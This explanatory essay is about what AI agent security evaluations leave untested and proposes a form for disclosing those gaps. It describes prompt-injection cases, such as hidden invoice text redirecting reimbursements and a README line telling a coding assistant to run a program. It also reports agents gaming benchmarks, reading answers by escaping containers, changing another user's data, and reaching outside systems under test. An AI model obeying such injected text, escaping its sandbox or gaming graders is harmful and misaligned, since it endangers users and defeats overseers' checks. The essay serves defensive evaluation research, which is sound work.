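# Reporting What AI Agent Evaluations Do Not Test

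## What agent evaluations test and leave out

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which can only give a person bad advice to act on, an agent can send an email or move money itself. Developers therefore test agents before release, mostly in artificial environments made of copied websites, simulated tools and isolated machines. These copies are simpler than the real products. For example, a copied company portal may have no working login, administrator functions or real file uploads, and readers of the published results may never learn what was missing. Proposals for dealing with these gaps would have developers report omissions in a standard form, test more, let outside auditors check the scope, or withhold some omissions from the public because attackers could exploit them.

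### An expense agent and its test

In a hypothetical product, an employee forwards receipts to an agent that files expenses. The agent opens the company's web portal, reads the receipts, fills in a claim, attaches the files and submits everything to a manager. The language model is only one part of this product. Another is the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, its memory and a rule for when to stop. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a review of 274 papers, divides an agent's work into a loop of eight stages, from perceiving the request through planning and executing to reflecting on the output. Simple agents skip some of these stages.

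The evaluation environment is all the websites, tools, accounts, files and machines the agent can access during a test. For example, the developer of the expense agent might build a copy of the portal with the same forms, one employee account and a folder of sample receipts.

An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can influence or enter a system. Shahriar and colleagues use the term for the channels through which an attacker can reach the agent, such as the user's request or a tool's output. The whole product's attack surface also includes the portal's ordinary software flaws, since an attacker can steer the agent towards them.

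Prompt injection is the attack that matters most for such a product. It hides instructions in material the agent reads, so that the agent acts for the attacker. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, separates direct injection, where the attacker writes to the model, from indirect injection, where the instructions are in a web page, an email or a PDF. In one of its examples, a user asks a coding assistant to set up a popular software project, and the project's introductory file contains a line telling the AI to download and run a program. The line enters the model's context along with everything else, the model includes it in the plan, and the command-line tool runs the program. For the expense agent, the equivalent is a hotel invoice with a line of tiny white text telling it to change the bank account for reimbursements to one given in the text. Cleaning the input and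 marking off outside text help, but Dehghantanha does not yet consider them reliable.

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. Prompt injection benchmarks such as AgentDojo report it, and Shahriar and colleagues found few other measures that allow comparison across studies. Some testers give the rate per attempt, while others give the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, which can be much higher. If 4 of 200 malicious invoices work, the rate is 2% per attempt. An attacker who sends ten invoices, each with an independent 2% chance, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

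The developer then uses such a number to make a safety claim, a statement that the system is acceptably safe under stated conditions. An example is "the expense agent resists 98% of injection attempts through receipts". The conditions should include a threat model, which describes who might attack, what access they would have and what they would be trying to achieve. The copy of the portal matters here because the conditions should also include the environment in which the agent was attacked.

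### Three parts the copy might lack

The login in the copy is a stub, a simplified stand-in that accepts whatever the agent types, so testing with it can't reveal the problems a real login creates. The real portal signs people out after twenty idle minutes, and an agent that waits longer than that for an answer returns to a login page with its claim half finished. It may then submit the claim twice, search the mailbox for a password, or type one into a look-alike page opened from a link in a malicious receipt. Password reset is worse because the reset link arrives by email, which the agent reads. An attacker can request a reset, get the agent to forward the message, and take over the account. Delegated permissions raise a different problem. If an assistant files claims for three executives, the agent needs a token (a digital key) that lets it act for all three, and companies often issue tokens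 that grant more access than the job requires. Dehghantanha lists over-broad tokens as a typical precondition for attacks through cloud services, which can end with the attacker moving from one system into others.

Some well-known environments skip login. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's management system, with 812 tasks for web agents. It logs every user in automatically with a "pre-cached cookie", a saved file that marks the user as already signed in. The instructions to its baseline agents also point to a page that lists the account names and passwords for all the sites. The sites run real open-source software, so they include login code, but the tasks start after login. The cookie did make the environment more realistic in another respect, by giving each site a user with a particular role and history,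 where earlier environments had treated all users as identical.

The copy also lacks administrator endpoints, which are server addresses where a program can request functions that change other people's data, such as replacing an employee's bank details, approving a claim or adding a user. The expense agent could misuse one in two ways. It might run under the account of a finance clerk who is authorized to use these functions, so that one malicious invoice redirects everybody's reimbursements. Or the portal might hide the administrator buttons from ordinary employees while the server fails to check who sent a request. A person who sees no button rarely goes further, but an agent with a command line can send the request directly. A related flaw lets anyone read a colleague's claim by changing claim number 1041 to 1042 in the web address. In a copy with a single employee and no administrator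 functions, these attacks have no target, so the tester records zero successes, the same result as if the agent had resisted them.

Two environments show how builders simplify permissions. Zhou and colleagues gave the user of the shop's management system the role of owner, with full rights to read and write everything, although they note that an employee in a real shop might be able to edit products but not customer data. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software firm with 175 office tasks. Its staff roster lists the tested agent's role, responsibilities, project and chat channels as "All". The roster describes jobs, not access rights, so this only suggests that the agent worked without the limits of an ordinary account. There is similar evidence in one failure case, where an agent that could not find the right person to ask on the company chat renamed another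 user to match the name it was looking for. Xu and colleagues rightly present this as a false shortcut, but the agent also changed another user's data, which few real companies would let an ordinary account do.

File handling is the third. The real portal accepts PDFs, photographs and spreadsheets, passes them to a parser that extracts the text, and stores them in a folder. The parser may pick up white-on-white text that a human reviewer would not see. A malformed file may crash the parser or, at worst, make it run the attacker's code. A file name that contains "../" may cause a poorly secured server to write outside the intended folder, a flaw known as path traversal. The agent also chooses which file to attach, and it may attach a passport scan instead of a taxi receipt. Dehghantanha treats uploaded documents as hostile by default, and cites one study that found 19 flaws allowing remote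 code execution across 11 frameworks for building such applications. If the test copy gives the agent the receipts as plain text, the injection attempts still reach the agent, but the test does not cover the parser, the storage or the choice of file.

A recent benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) from the research group XLANG Lab, comes close to the invented product. Its lead example is an expense claim in a self-hosted reimbursement portal. The agent follows a PDF guideline, finds the right amount among noisy receipts, traces orders through an email account and a bank site, recovers employee details from an earlier report and asks the user about an inconsistency. Partway through, a new email changes what the agent should do. This is far richer than a folder of clean text, but the ten kinds of difficulty used to label the tasks all concern the work itself, and none involves an attacker. The new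 email could have been used to test prompt injection, but it contains genuine information. This is not a flaw in a benchmark of ability, but it becomes one if someone cites the score as evidence of safety.

A part of the product can also be present in the test environment but go untested because the agent never reaches it. *OSWorld 2.0* uses a similar category in its analysis of failed runs. It marks each difficulty as handled, blocked or "untested", where "untested" means that the agent never reached the difficulty, failed for an unrelated reason or took a shortcut past it. For example, an expense agent that writes claims straight into the portal's database skips the upload form, so the run doesn't test the form. Shortcuts are common. Epoch AI, a research group, found that about 15% of the tasks in the original OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, need only a command line, and that agents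 can do another 30% by using scripts in place of much of the intended clicking.

### Gaps in the product and gaps in the apparatus

So far we have covered parts of the product that are missing from the test, but the test apparatus can also have weaknesses. The apparatus is everything that runs and contains the evaluation: the containers that isolate the agent, the network routes out of them, the credentials left inside them, and the grader, which is the program that decides whether the agent succeeded. Suppose the expense agent's grader only checks the database for a claim with the right amount. An agent that files the claim correctly but also emails the receipts to a stranger would pass.

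Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *OSWorld* that their graders check whether the agent completed the task but do little to detect damage along the way. They write that they found no efficient way to detect side effects. Two years later, the benchmark's successor included side-effect checks for a subset of its tasks. These checks caught problems that a grader looking only at task completion would have missed. One agent pushed a software project to a code-hosting site as asked but leaked a secret key along with it. Another noticed that the disk had about 398 MB free but still downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk.

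Graders also accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones. One WebArena scoring rule accepts any answer that contains the expected text, so an agent asked for one customer's name could in principle list them all. *WebArena Verified*, a later audit of all 812 tasks, replaced this kind of matching and added checks of the sites' underlying data. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (XLANG Lab, 2025) describes how about ten people spent two months fixing more than 300 reported issues in OSWorld, which had already undergone some 400 hours of checking before its first release. Some graders had marked correct solutions as wrong. Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of OSWorld tasks have errors serious enough to invalidate them, a rate it considers normal for a benchmark. The *OSWorld 2.0* team now searches in advance for graders that would accept incorrect solutions. For example, a grader for a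 task that asks for a walking route might also accept a driving route through the same points.

The two kinds of gap weaken a safety claim in different ways. If the copy has no administrator functions, the 2% for malicious invoices may still be right for what the developer tested, but readers can't assume it holds for the rest. If the grader overlooks successful attacks, the 2% itself is wrong. Weak containment, as in the 2026 incidents in which agents under test got into outside systems, can also hurt people unconnected to the product. A developer who carefully lists every missing part of the portal may still not have checked the test apparatus.

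### Why builders leave things out

Reproducibility is the reason builders give most often. Two agents are comparable only if they face the same site in the same state, and live sites change. Zhou and colleagues kept their environment off the live web to avoid CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that tell people from programs), unpredictable edits and configuration changes, and they can restore a site to its starting state in a minute or less. The original *OSWorld* used some live sites, which caused problems. XLANG Lab lists shopping sites that blocked the agent as a robot, a sports site that refused visitors from some regions, and a speed-test site that removed an export function that a task needed. The maintainers began to build simulated pages for the affected tasks, and *OSWorld 2.0* runs on 31 self-hosted sites. On the website for the original *OSWorld*, XLANG Lab lets users drop eight Google Drive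 tasks because they depend on the network, leaving 361 of 369.

Some parts of a product are harder to reproduce in an evaluation than others. A CAPTCHA is an obstacle to a fair comparison, but it also helps protect a real portal. Session expiry depends on the clock, and a password reset depends on a message from another system. The same properties often make a component both hard to reproduce and relevant to security, so evaluation designers are likely to leave out login early, even if nobody decides it is unimportant.

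Building and running these tests also takes time and money. Xie and colleagues spent about 1,800 hours on their tasks, roughly five hours for each. Xu and colleagues spent about 3,000, or 17 hours per task, and some of their complex tasks took more than ten hours to design, build and check. Running *OSWorld 2.0* with Claude Opus 4.8 in its best-scoring configuration costs about $72 per task, or about $7,800 for a single pass through the 108 tasks. An injection test multiplies that cost because it repeats each task with many attacks. Adding a second employee account with its own claims, permissions and history takes less time and money, but somebody still has to build it and keep it consistent.

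Legal limits on testing are narrower. Xie and colleagues run their main set of tasks on Ubuntu, which is free, and offer 43 tasks for Windows, which users must activate themselves for copyright reasons. *OSWorld 2.0* substitutes synthetic records for real ones where privacy or public release requires it. If a company rents its expense portal from a vendor, attacking the vendor's login page without permission may break the contract or the law.

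Builders also want to avoid harming real systems. Xie and colleagues run agents in virtual machines, which are simulated computers inside a real one, so that an agent cannot do irreversible damage to the host. Xu and colleagues isolate the agent's workspace for the same reason. A test of the expense agent that used the real payment system would pay out real money whenever an attack worked.

Ease of grading is the least visible reason because it affects which tasks exist. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are relatively simple because programs have to grade them. Xie and colleagues favoured open-source applications partly because their internals are easier to read for scoring. A tester can check with one database query whether the claim has the right amount. To check that the agent changed nothing else in the portal, for any employee, the tester has to compare the whole system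 before and after and judge which differences matter.

Most of these are good reasons, and a test that ignored them would often produce no usable number. The builders disclosed their choices, but in scattered places: the cookie is mentioned in an appendix on user roles, the missing side-effect checks in a discussion of future work, and the agent's unlimited role in a fictional staff list. Readers therefore have to know where to look to find out whether a score covers login.

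## The case for stating what was not tested

One proposal is to collect these scattered disclosures in an omission statement, a structured record of which parts of a product an evaluation did not test, why the testers left them out, and how that limits the safety claim. The statement would appear beside the score, so a company choosing an expense agent could check whether login was tested without searching an appendix on user roles. Supporters accept that a narrow test can be worth running and don't necessarily want more tests, but they want whoever publishes the result to describe it accurately. They argue that a claim covers only the conditions tested, that readers tend to assume it covers more, and that the tester should name the gaps because the tester can do so with less effort than anyone else.

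### Why the tester should name the gaps

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used prompt injection benchmark, shows how much a score depends on the test conditions. It simulates an office workspace (email, a calendar and a cloud drive), the workplace chat service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. Each environment has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. A test case pairs one user task with one injection task. The software plants the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as an email or a web page, and the agent then works on the user's request. A short program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task, the attacker's, or both. The first version paired 40 user tasks with 6 injection tasks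 in the workspace, 21 with 5 in Slack, 20 with 7 in travel and 16 with 9 in the bank, for a total of 629 cases. GPT-4o, the model the team studied most closely, carried out the attacker's goal in about 48% of them.

In all these cases the attacker's text reaches the model through tool output, meaning what a tool returns, such as the body of an email. Someone who controls a tool could also put text in its description, which the model reads before deciding which tool to use. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put identical text in both places and ran 13 models on the AgentDojo tasks. The attack success rate for Gemini-3-Flash was 8.8% through tool output and 74.6% through the description. For GPT-4.1 it was 54.9% through tool output and 6.8% through the description. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order between the two, so a buyer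 who compared two models on tool output alone would often have chosen the one that did worse on descriptions.

For a typical model the difference was small. When Sakib and colleagues used the worse of the two rates instead of the tool-output rate, the figure rose by 9.1 percentage points on average but by only 1.4 at the median, because a few models account for most of the increase. They also predicted which channel would be riskier for a model in a new environment from its results in the other three, and were right 76.9% of the time. A narrow test therefore provides some information about conditions outside it. But readers could not tell from the tool-output scores which models were the exceptions. Gemini-3-Flash, for example, looked like one of the safer choices because its tool-output rate was 8.8%, compared with an average of 37.5%.

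That experiment compares two ways into the same agent, so it doesn't show what happens when a whole component is missing. More direct evidence comes from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. CAISI staff added three kinds of attack to AgentDojo because the benchmark lacked them. In one, the agent had a command line on a machine standing in for the user's computer, and injected text contained instructions to download and run a program from an untrusted address. The other two aimed to steal large amounts of user data, such as every file in a cloud drive, and to send personalized phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had been among the most resistant models on AgentDojo, yet CAISI frequently succeeded with all three kinds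 of attack.

The evidence that readers assume wider coverage is more indirect. Sakib and colleagues observe that benchmark papers usually test one channel and then report the rate as a property of the model. The names of the environments may add to the problem, since AgentDojo's "Banking" suggests a bank but is a handful of functions that read and change a small set of records. Readers also can't fill the gaps by consulting several benchmarks if they all leave out the same things. Shahriar and colleagues found that existing benchmarks concentrate on the user's request and on tool responses, and largely neglect messages between agents and the agent's reflection on its own output. None of this evidence measures what readers believe. A better test would be to show people a score and ask them what it covered.

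A benchmark's name doesn't fully identify which tests were run. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo as having over 900 combinations of tasks, not 629, probably because the workspace now has 14 injection tasks instead of 6, which would bring the total to 949. Two papers can therefore report AgentDojo scores for different sets of attacks.

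The claim about effort is easier to defend. A developer who writes a login that accepts any password knows that it does, while a reader has to find this in the code, if the code is public. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use simulated online services, shows what a builder can disclose with little extra work. It lists each service's omissions in a table, including authentication (the check on who is signing in), webhooks (automatic notifications from one service to another) and usage quotas. It also discloses that its copy of Google Docs supports 5 of the 40 request types in one of the real service's main functions. An outsider would have had to compare the code with Google's documentation to find that number.

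Testers should therefore state the gaps they know about, at least if they publish a safety claim that someone might rely on. The argument is weaker for gaps that would take weeks of research to discover. It also gives testers no incentive to report gaps that make their product look worse, so some people prefer outside auditors.

### From datasheets to evaluation cards

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modeled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A dataset's creators explain how they collected the data, what it is suitable for, and which tasks it should not be used for. They also say whether any information is missing from individual records and, if so, why. An omission statement likewise needs to give both the gap and the reason, but a datasheet covers only the dataset. In our expense agent's test, even an excellent datasheet for the folder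 of sample receipts would not mention that the copied portal had no working login.

Model cards followed in 2019. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues designed them as short documents to accompany trained models, with sections on intended uses, out-of-scope uses, and caveats and recommendations. Developers can use the last section to mention groups of people missing from the evaluation data, or further tests that the results suggest. This suits a face classifier, where the important gaps are often in who appears in the data. The out-of-scope section does not cover untested surfaces, because it warns customers against uses the developer did not intend, and an employee who signs in to the expense portal is using the product as intended. The developer could note in the caveats section that nobody tested the login, but only if they thought of it. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025)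 adds that the model card has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations.

FactSheets, also from 2019, document an AI service instead of a single model. Dhar and colleagues consider this a drawback because they want to report on general-purpose models separately from any deployment, and fields on customer workflows or service monitoring may not apply to a model alone. For an agent, though, the service is close to the right unit to document, since it includes login, permissions and file handling. A statement of what was not tested might therefore fit more naturally in a FactSheet than in the better-known model card.

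System cards are reports that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish with a new model or product. They cover more than model cards do, often including safeguards, tools and the results of attacks by hired testers. Each developer decides what to include, so if a card omits login testing, no blank field shows the omission.

The remaining templates deal with evaluations themselves. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, start from the worry that even a rigorous evaluation can mislead if someone reports it selectively. They want auditors to explain their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout a report, and to cover six features:

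- who the auditors are
- what they evaluated, including whether it was the model or the scaffold around it
- how they did it
- what access and resources they had
- how the developer chose and paid them
- who reviewed the work

Auditors can add this information to a system card instead of publishing a separate document. An auditor who took the second feature and the principle on limitations seriously would probably report a missing login. But both are general headings, so an auditor could truthfully describe the scope as "We tested the agent with its scaffold in a simulated portal" without mentioning the login.

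The literature behind the template may explain the emphasis. Staufer and colleagues scored 25 papers on how strongly each recommends reporting a given item. Reporting assumptions, or what testers took for granted, was a central argument in 23 of them. Reporting limitations, or what the test could not show, was central in 12, and 11 did not mention it.

*EvalCards*, which draws on a review of 68 papers, provides a more concrete form. Developers fill in the kinds of input and output they tested, the languages, the capability and safety results with their benchmarks and settings, and any third-party risk assessments. Dhar and colleagues argue that a claim of multilingual support doesn't establish which languages were tested. Similarly, when a model accepts both images and text, readers need to know whether a result involved both. The same reasoning applies to login and file uploads. The form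 has no rows for these, but a developer could use the footnotes to say whether they were tested.

STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, specifies what a developer's model report should include about an evaluation, but its first version is for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Those tests often consist of expert questions rather than tasks in a copy of a product with accounts and files.

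The most ambitious of these projects is *Evaluation Cards*, for which Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers, interviewed 12 practitioners and policy people, and built an online system that assembles a record for each published result. The system covers 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results. Their framework follows an evaluation through five stages, from design and preparation through execution to later use and publication. The software links each score to a particular benchmark, subset and metric. An AgentDojo score, for example, could be linked to the banking tasks and the attack success rate rather than just to AgentDojo, but readers would still not learn from this what the simulated bank lacks.

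The software fills most fields from existing material, such as benchmark papers and run logs, because manual forms have a poor record of adoption. Reuel and colleagues therefore included only items likely to appear in published documents, and evaluators don't have to fill in every field. This is a sensible way to get broad coverage quickly, but the software can't extract an omission, such as a missing login, unless the builder mentions it somewhere. Since the system's benchmark records include limitations, a builder could publish the omissions once, and the software could then show them beside every score.

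None of these published outlines requires an entry for parts of a product that are missing from the test. Audit cards come closest in principle. The closest example in practice is the table in *MultiVerse*, but that is a single benchmark, and it disclosed this voluntarily.

### Fields for an omission statement

The record below combines features of these documents and is not an existing standard. The third column gives example entries for the hypothetical expense agent's login.

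| Field | What the tester writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | The part of the product, in terms a customer would recognize | Employee login, including session expiry and password reset |
| Present in the product | Yes, no or planned | Yes |
| Status in the test | Exercised, stubbed or absent | Stubbed: accepts any password |
| Reason | Why the tester simplified it or left it out | Session timers made runs hard to repeat |
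| Effect on the claim | What the result does not support | The 2% rate excludes attacks through password-reset emails |
| Date | When the entry was correct, with versions of the product and the test | 3 March 2026, portal version 4.1, test version 2 |

The list of surfaces should come from the product. A tester who starts from the test environment will list its contents accurately but may overlook parts of the product that it lacks. *X-AgentRed* (2026), a project that attacks personal agents in simulated services, shows that a long inventory is feasible. It reports 914 tools across 30 services, including 125 for the project tracker Jira, 25 for the login provider Okta and a single command-line tool. This inventory is useful, but customers who use a service outside those 30 have to notice for themselves that it is missing.

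The second field keeps the record from filling up with harmless gaps. If the expense agent accepts only typed claims, it doesn't matter that the test has no file uploads. "Planned" is there because products change after a test, and a developer who knows uploads are coming next month should mention it.

The status field should distinguish real components from stand-ins. *X-AgentRed* has tools for Okta, but the language model Claude Opus 4.8 writes each tool's response from the scenario's starting state and earlier calls. An agent may receive a convincing message about a failed login even though there is no login system. Such a test can show how the agent reacts to the message, but not whether the real system would have stopped an attacker. The status can also vary between models in the same study. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's interface accepts at most 256 tools, so in each scenario it received the required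 tools plus others up to that limit, while the other agents could use all 914.

The fourth field, the reason for the gap, follows datasheets and the principle of justification in audit cards. It helps readers judge whether the gap is likely to persist. A tester who ran out of time may fill it next quarter, while one who couldn't get the vendor's permission probably won't. Stating the reason also makes weak excuses easier to spot.

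Stating how an omission affects the claim is the hardest part, and existing documents handle it least well. *MultiVerse* lists omissions for each service, but its table has no column for how they affect the score. For most readers, the effect matters more than the omission. "Webhooks absent" means little to a purchasing manager, who would understand "we did not test whether a false payment notice can trigger a refund".

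An omission statement needs a date because it can go out of date, as audit findings can. Staufer and colleagues ask auditors to state when their findings become obsolete, for example after substantial further training of the model, a change in system components or a new deployment context. If the portal adds single sign-on in April, an entry from March describes an earlier version of the product.

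### A record for AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a good case for trying out these fields because it is unusually well documented. Its code, the outputs of all the models and a long data card (a structured description of a dataset) are published. The record below describes the first version, from June 2024. AgentDojo isn't a product, so the product column lists what a real assistant for email, chat, travel or banking would normally have.

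Some entries come straight from the paper. Others are inferences, mostly from *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), which presents a security method and lists AgentDojo's functions rewritten in the programming language Scala. The rewritten functions may differ from the originals, so anyone who needs to be certain about the inferred entries would need to check AgentDojo's original code.

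| Surface | In a real product | In AgentDojo | Reason | Effect on the claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Yes | Absent | None given | No evidence on session expiry, password reset or false login pages | Inferred |
| Permissions | Yes | Stubbed: files have sharing levels, but no access check is apparent | None given | No evidence on whether a limited account would contain a hijacked agent | Inferred |
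| Administrator functions | Yes, for some accounts | Partly exercised: the agent can invite and remove chat users | User tasks need some of them | Covers misuse of available functions, not attempts to reach forbidden ones | Invitations stated, the rest inferred |
| File handling | Yes | Stubbed: files are text | Images left for future work | Covers instructions in a file's text, not flaws in the software that opens it | Text stated, the rest inferred |
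| Memory across sessions | Often | Absent | Not covered yet | No evidence on attacks that wait for a later task | Stated for several tasks in one context, inferred for stored memory |
| Real network services | Yes | Stubbed: all services and web pages are simulated | Programs can check the final state | No evidence on redirects, outages or server flaws | Simulation stated, the reason inferred |

The way Debenedetti and colleagues built their tools probably explains why they gave no reason for omitting login. They wrote the user tasks first and then built the 74 tools needed to solve them. No task required the agent to sign in, so nobody had to write a login function. Builders who work this way may not notice that they have left anything out.

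Account security appears in AgentDojo in other forms, such as an attacker's goal of having the agent forward an emailed security code. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), which extends AgentDojo's banking tasks, includes requests to change a password after suspicious transactions and to switch on two-factor authentication. But in the Scala list, the function for changing the password takes only the new password. A real bank would normally ask for the old one or for a second confirmation, which might stop a hijacked agent. If the original code works the same way, AgentDojo makes this danger look greater than it is. A missing component can therefore make a result too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, and the effect field should state which, if the tester knows.

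AgentDojo's permissions may also be looser than those in a real workplace. In the same list, the function for reading a chat inbox takes a user's name. *AutoDojo* (2026), which reprints AgentDojo's tasks, includes one in which the agent must find details in a message from Bob in Alice's inbox. AgentDojo's default instructions name the user as Emma Johnson, so the agent apparently reads somebody else's messages as a normal part of its work. A real chat service would not let an ordinary employee do this. An attacker who hijacks the simulated agent may therefore reach more data than one who hijacks a real employee's assistant.

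The small research environment simulates several administrator functions. Ordinary user tasks include inviting a new colleague to Slack and adding her to channels, and another function removes a user. However, there seems to be no account that lacks these rights. Each tool is a Python function that receives the simulated data directly, so there is no separate server that could fail to check who sent a request. The attack described earlier, in which an agent with a command line calls a hidden administrator function, therefore cannot occur here.

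File handling is simpler still. A file in the cloud drive consists of a name, an owner, some text and a few other details, and all the data in the four environments comes to 136 KB. With files this simple, a tester can hide an instruction in a bill to see whether the agent follows it, and can check which file the agent shares or attaches, but can't find a flaw in a PDF parser.

The entry on memory affects one of the paper's main results. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence in which the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any outside text. An agent asked to summarize emails selects only the tool for reading them, so it has no payment tool to use if an injected instruction tells it to send money. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. They point out that the defence might fail if a user gives the agent several tasks without clearing its context, because the injected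 text could tell the agent to wait until a later task requires the payment tool. AgentDojo doesn't test that situation. The 7.5% figure is therefore reasonable for an agent that starts each task with a cleared context, but it may be too low for a personal assistant that works through a day of requests.

After CAISI's additions, real network services went from untested to partly tested. *agentdojo inspect*, the US government's modified version of AgentDojo, has a terminal environment and tasks that test whether an attacker can run code there. It also adds tasks on mass data theft, which the original project has since adopted. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version for a popular evaluation framework, puts the terminal in a separate suite of 42 user tasks and 15 injection tasks that users can switch off. For comparison, Inspect Evals prints scores from the original leaderboard, which exclude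 this suite. A reader who sees "AgentDojo, 2025" can't tell whether the agent had a command line, so the date field also needs the version and settings.

The status field also needs a fourth value, "present but not attacked". Every model in AgentDojo reads the tool descriptions, so it would be wrong to mark them as absent or stubbed. But the original attacks never used them, and Sakib and colleagues found large differences when attacks did use them. For a surface marked "exercised", the tester should also name the attack, because success rates on the same surface can vary widely between attacks. The AgentDojo data card warns that running only the default attacks is not a suitable way to evaluate robustness. CAISI staff, working with the UK AI Security Institute, later developed new attacks against the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the success rate in the workspace rose from 11% for the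 strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one.

### Why a limitations paragraph may not be enough

Most research papers already discuss their limitations, so one can reasonably ask what another form would add. For example, *DolphinBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' memory, states that its simulated apps support selected operations and errors but don't reproduce service outages or changes that other users make during a task. It explains that this simplification makes the tasks reproducible but leaves some difficulties of real deployments untested. A table with thirty rows marked "absent" would be longer than these few sentences and possibly less informative.

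Readers can't interpret what a paragraph leaves out. The one in *DolphinBench* covers outages but leaves out whether the apps have a login. They may have one, or the authors may have thought logins irrelevant to memory, or may not have considered them. A table row for login would require an answer, even if only "absent" or "not relevant". Fixed rows also make benchmarks easier to compare, because someone choosing between five could read down one column instead of searching five differently worded paragraphs.

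AgentDojo shows that being open about limitations doesn't ensure that a paper lists them all in one place. In the checklist at the end of the paper, Debenedetti and colleagues answered yes to whether they had described the limitations of their work. They pointed to their conclusion, where they propose several extensions, including stronger attacks, images and limits on the length of injected text. But the gap about several tasks in a row is in the discussion of a defence, and the warning about default attacks is in the data card. An appendix mentions that attackers can't influence where their text falls in a sorted list. Login, another gap, isn't mentioned in any of these places.

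The data card is the most useful evidence because it is a structured form that the team completed in detail. They recorded the size of the environment data, their plans for updates and whether others may safely adapt the benchmark. Under unsuitable uses, they gave the specific warning that CAISI's results later confirmed. But they were following guidelines for describing datasets, and the completed card has no entry for missing parts of a simulated application. One case can't prove that a row for login would have changed what they reported. Still, they answered the card's questions thoroughly, so the choice of questions probably matters.

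Forms also have problems. In the example card that Dhar and colleagues filled in for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, every cell under safety evaluations reads "N.A." Few paragraphs could show the gap as quickly, but a reader can't tell whether the developer ran no safety tests, ran some without publishing them, or thought them unnecessary for a model that others would train further. An omission statement would need separate words for "absent" and "unknown". Developers might also fill the effect field with the same cautious sentence every time, as happens with many legal disclaimers.

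For a small research benchmark that nobody cites as evidence of safety, a good paragraph is probably enough. The case for the form is strongest when a developer uses a score to sell or defend a product, because the readers are then less expert and have more to lose. The two formats also work well together. *MultiVerse* explains in its limitations section why the services were simulated, then refers readers to the table for details of each one. It adds that Google Calendar's behaviour was matched to recordings from live accounts, but the other services were not compared with the real ones from end to end, so the table can list only the known differences.

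## The case for testing more instead

A buyer would learn from a completed omission statement that nobody had tested the expense agent's login, but not whether an attacker could get in through it. Some security researchers would therefore put the effort into better tests, without necessarily opposing disclosure. They would argue that testing the login, unlike listing it as untested, might find a flaw that the developer can fix before release.

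### Three weaknesses of security benchmarks

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case. It covers agents that do security work, such as searching software for flaws, and illustrates its points with an imaginary benchmark called BrokenBench. BrokenBench gives an agent a set of programs, each with one known flaw, inside isolated containers. The agent can read the code, run the programs and use analysis tools. It must name the type of flaw, find the function that contains it and write a working attack. The correct answers are on the host machine, outside the containers.

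Agents can exploit weaknesses in the benchmark itself. In the BrokenBench example, the agent finds it can reach the software that manages the containers. It starts a new container with extra privileges, reads the answers from the host and gets a perfect score without analyzing any programs. Real benchmarks have similar problems. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated auditor that got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks.

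Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend stronger isolation, with separate privileges for the agent and the answers, so that the result doesn't depend on the agent's good behavior. They also recommend canaries, which are hidden random values that an agent has no legitimate reason to read. If a canary appears in the agent's output, the agent has read something it shouldn't have, and the testers should discard the score. Testers can also tell an agent to cheat, give it a budget of, say, $10,000, and treat the benchmark as secure enough if the agent can't break it for that amount. There is some evidence that such repairs work. When Wang and colleagues ran their auditor in a loop that also fixed the flaws it found, the share of tasks open to cheating fell from nearly all to under 10% on four benchmarks, including WebArena and OSWorld. These figures cover only the kinds of flaw the auditor checks for.

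Benchmarks also become outdated. Suppose BrokenBench came out in 2024. By 2026, the programs' maintainers have fixed most of the flaws and other people have published explanations of them, so a newly trained model may remember the answers. The benchmark also contains none of the newer kinds of flaw. *CVE-Factory* (2026) provides evidence of this with a benchmark that adds new software vulnerabilities as they become public. Nearly every model did worse on vulnerabilities published after its own release, probably because it knew the older software projects better, even if it had not memorized the exact fixes. Abdelnabi and colleagues want security benchmarks to work like a consumer price index, with a basket of tasks that changes as real systems change.

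The third weakness, runtime uncertainty, arises because an agent may act differently each time it attempts the same task, and because it writes code and looks up outside information during the test. In BrokenBench, an agent writes a testing program with a memory bug. The program crashes, and because the grader checks only for a crash, the agent gets credit for finding a flaw that exists only in its own code. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest repeating each task and reporting the worst result and the variation as well as the average. They also propose introspection, which means monitoring the agent's reasoning, code, tool calls and file access during the test, preferably from outside its environment. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends also logging the grader's input, rubric and decision, so that a reviewer could see which program had crashed.

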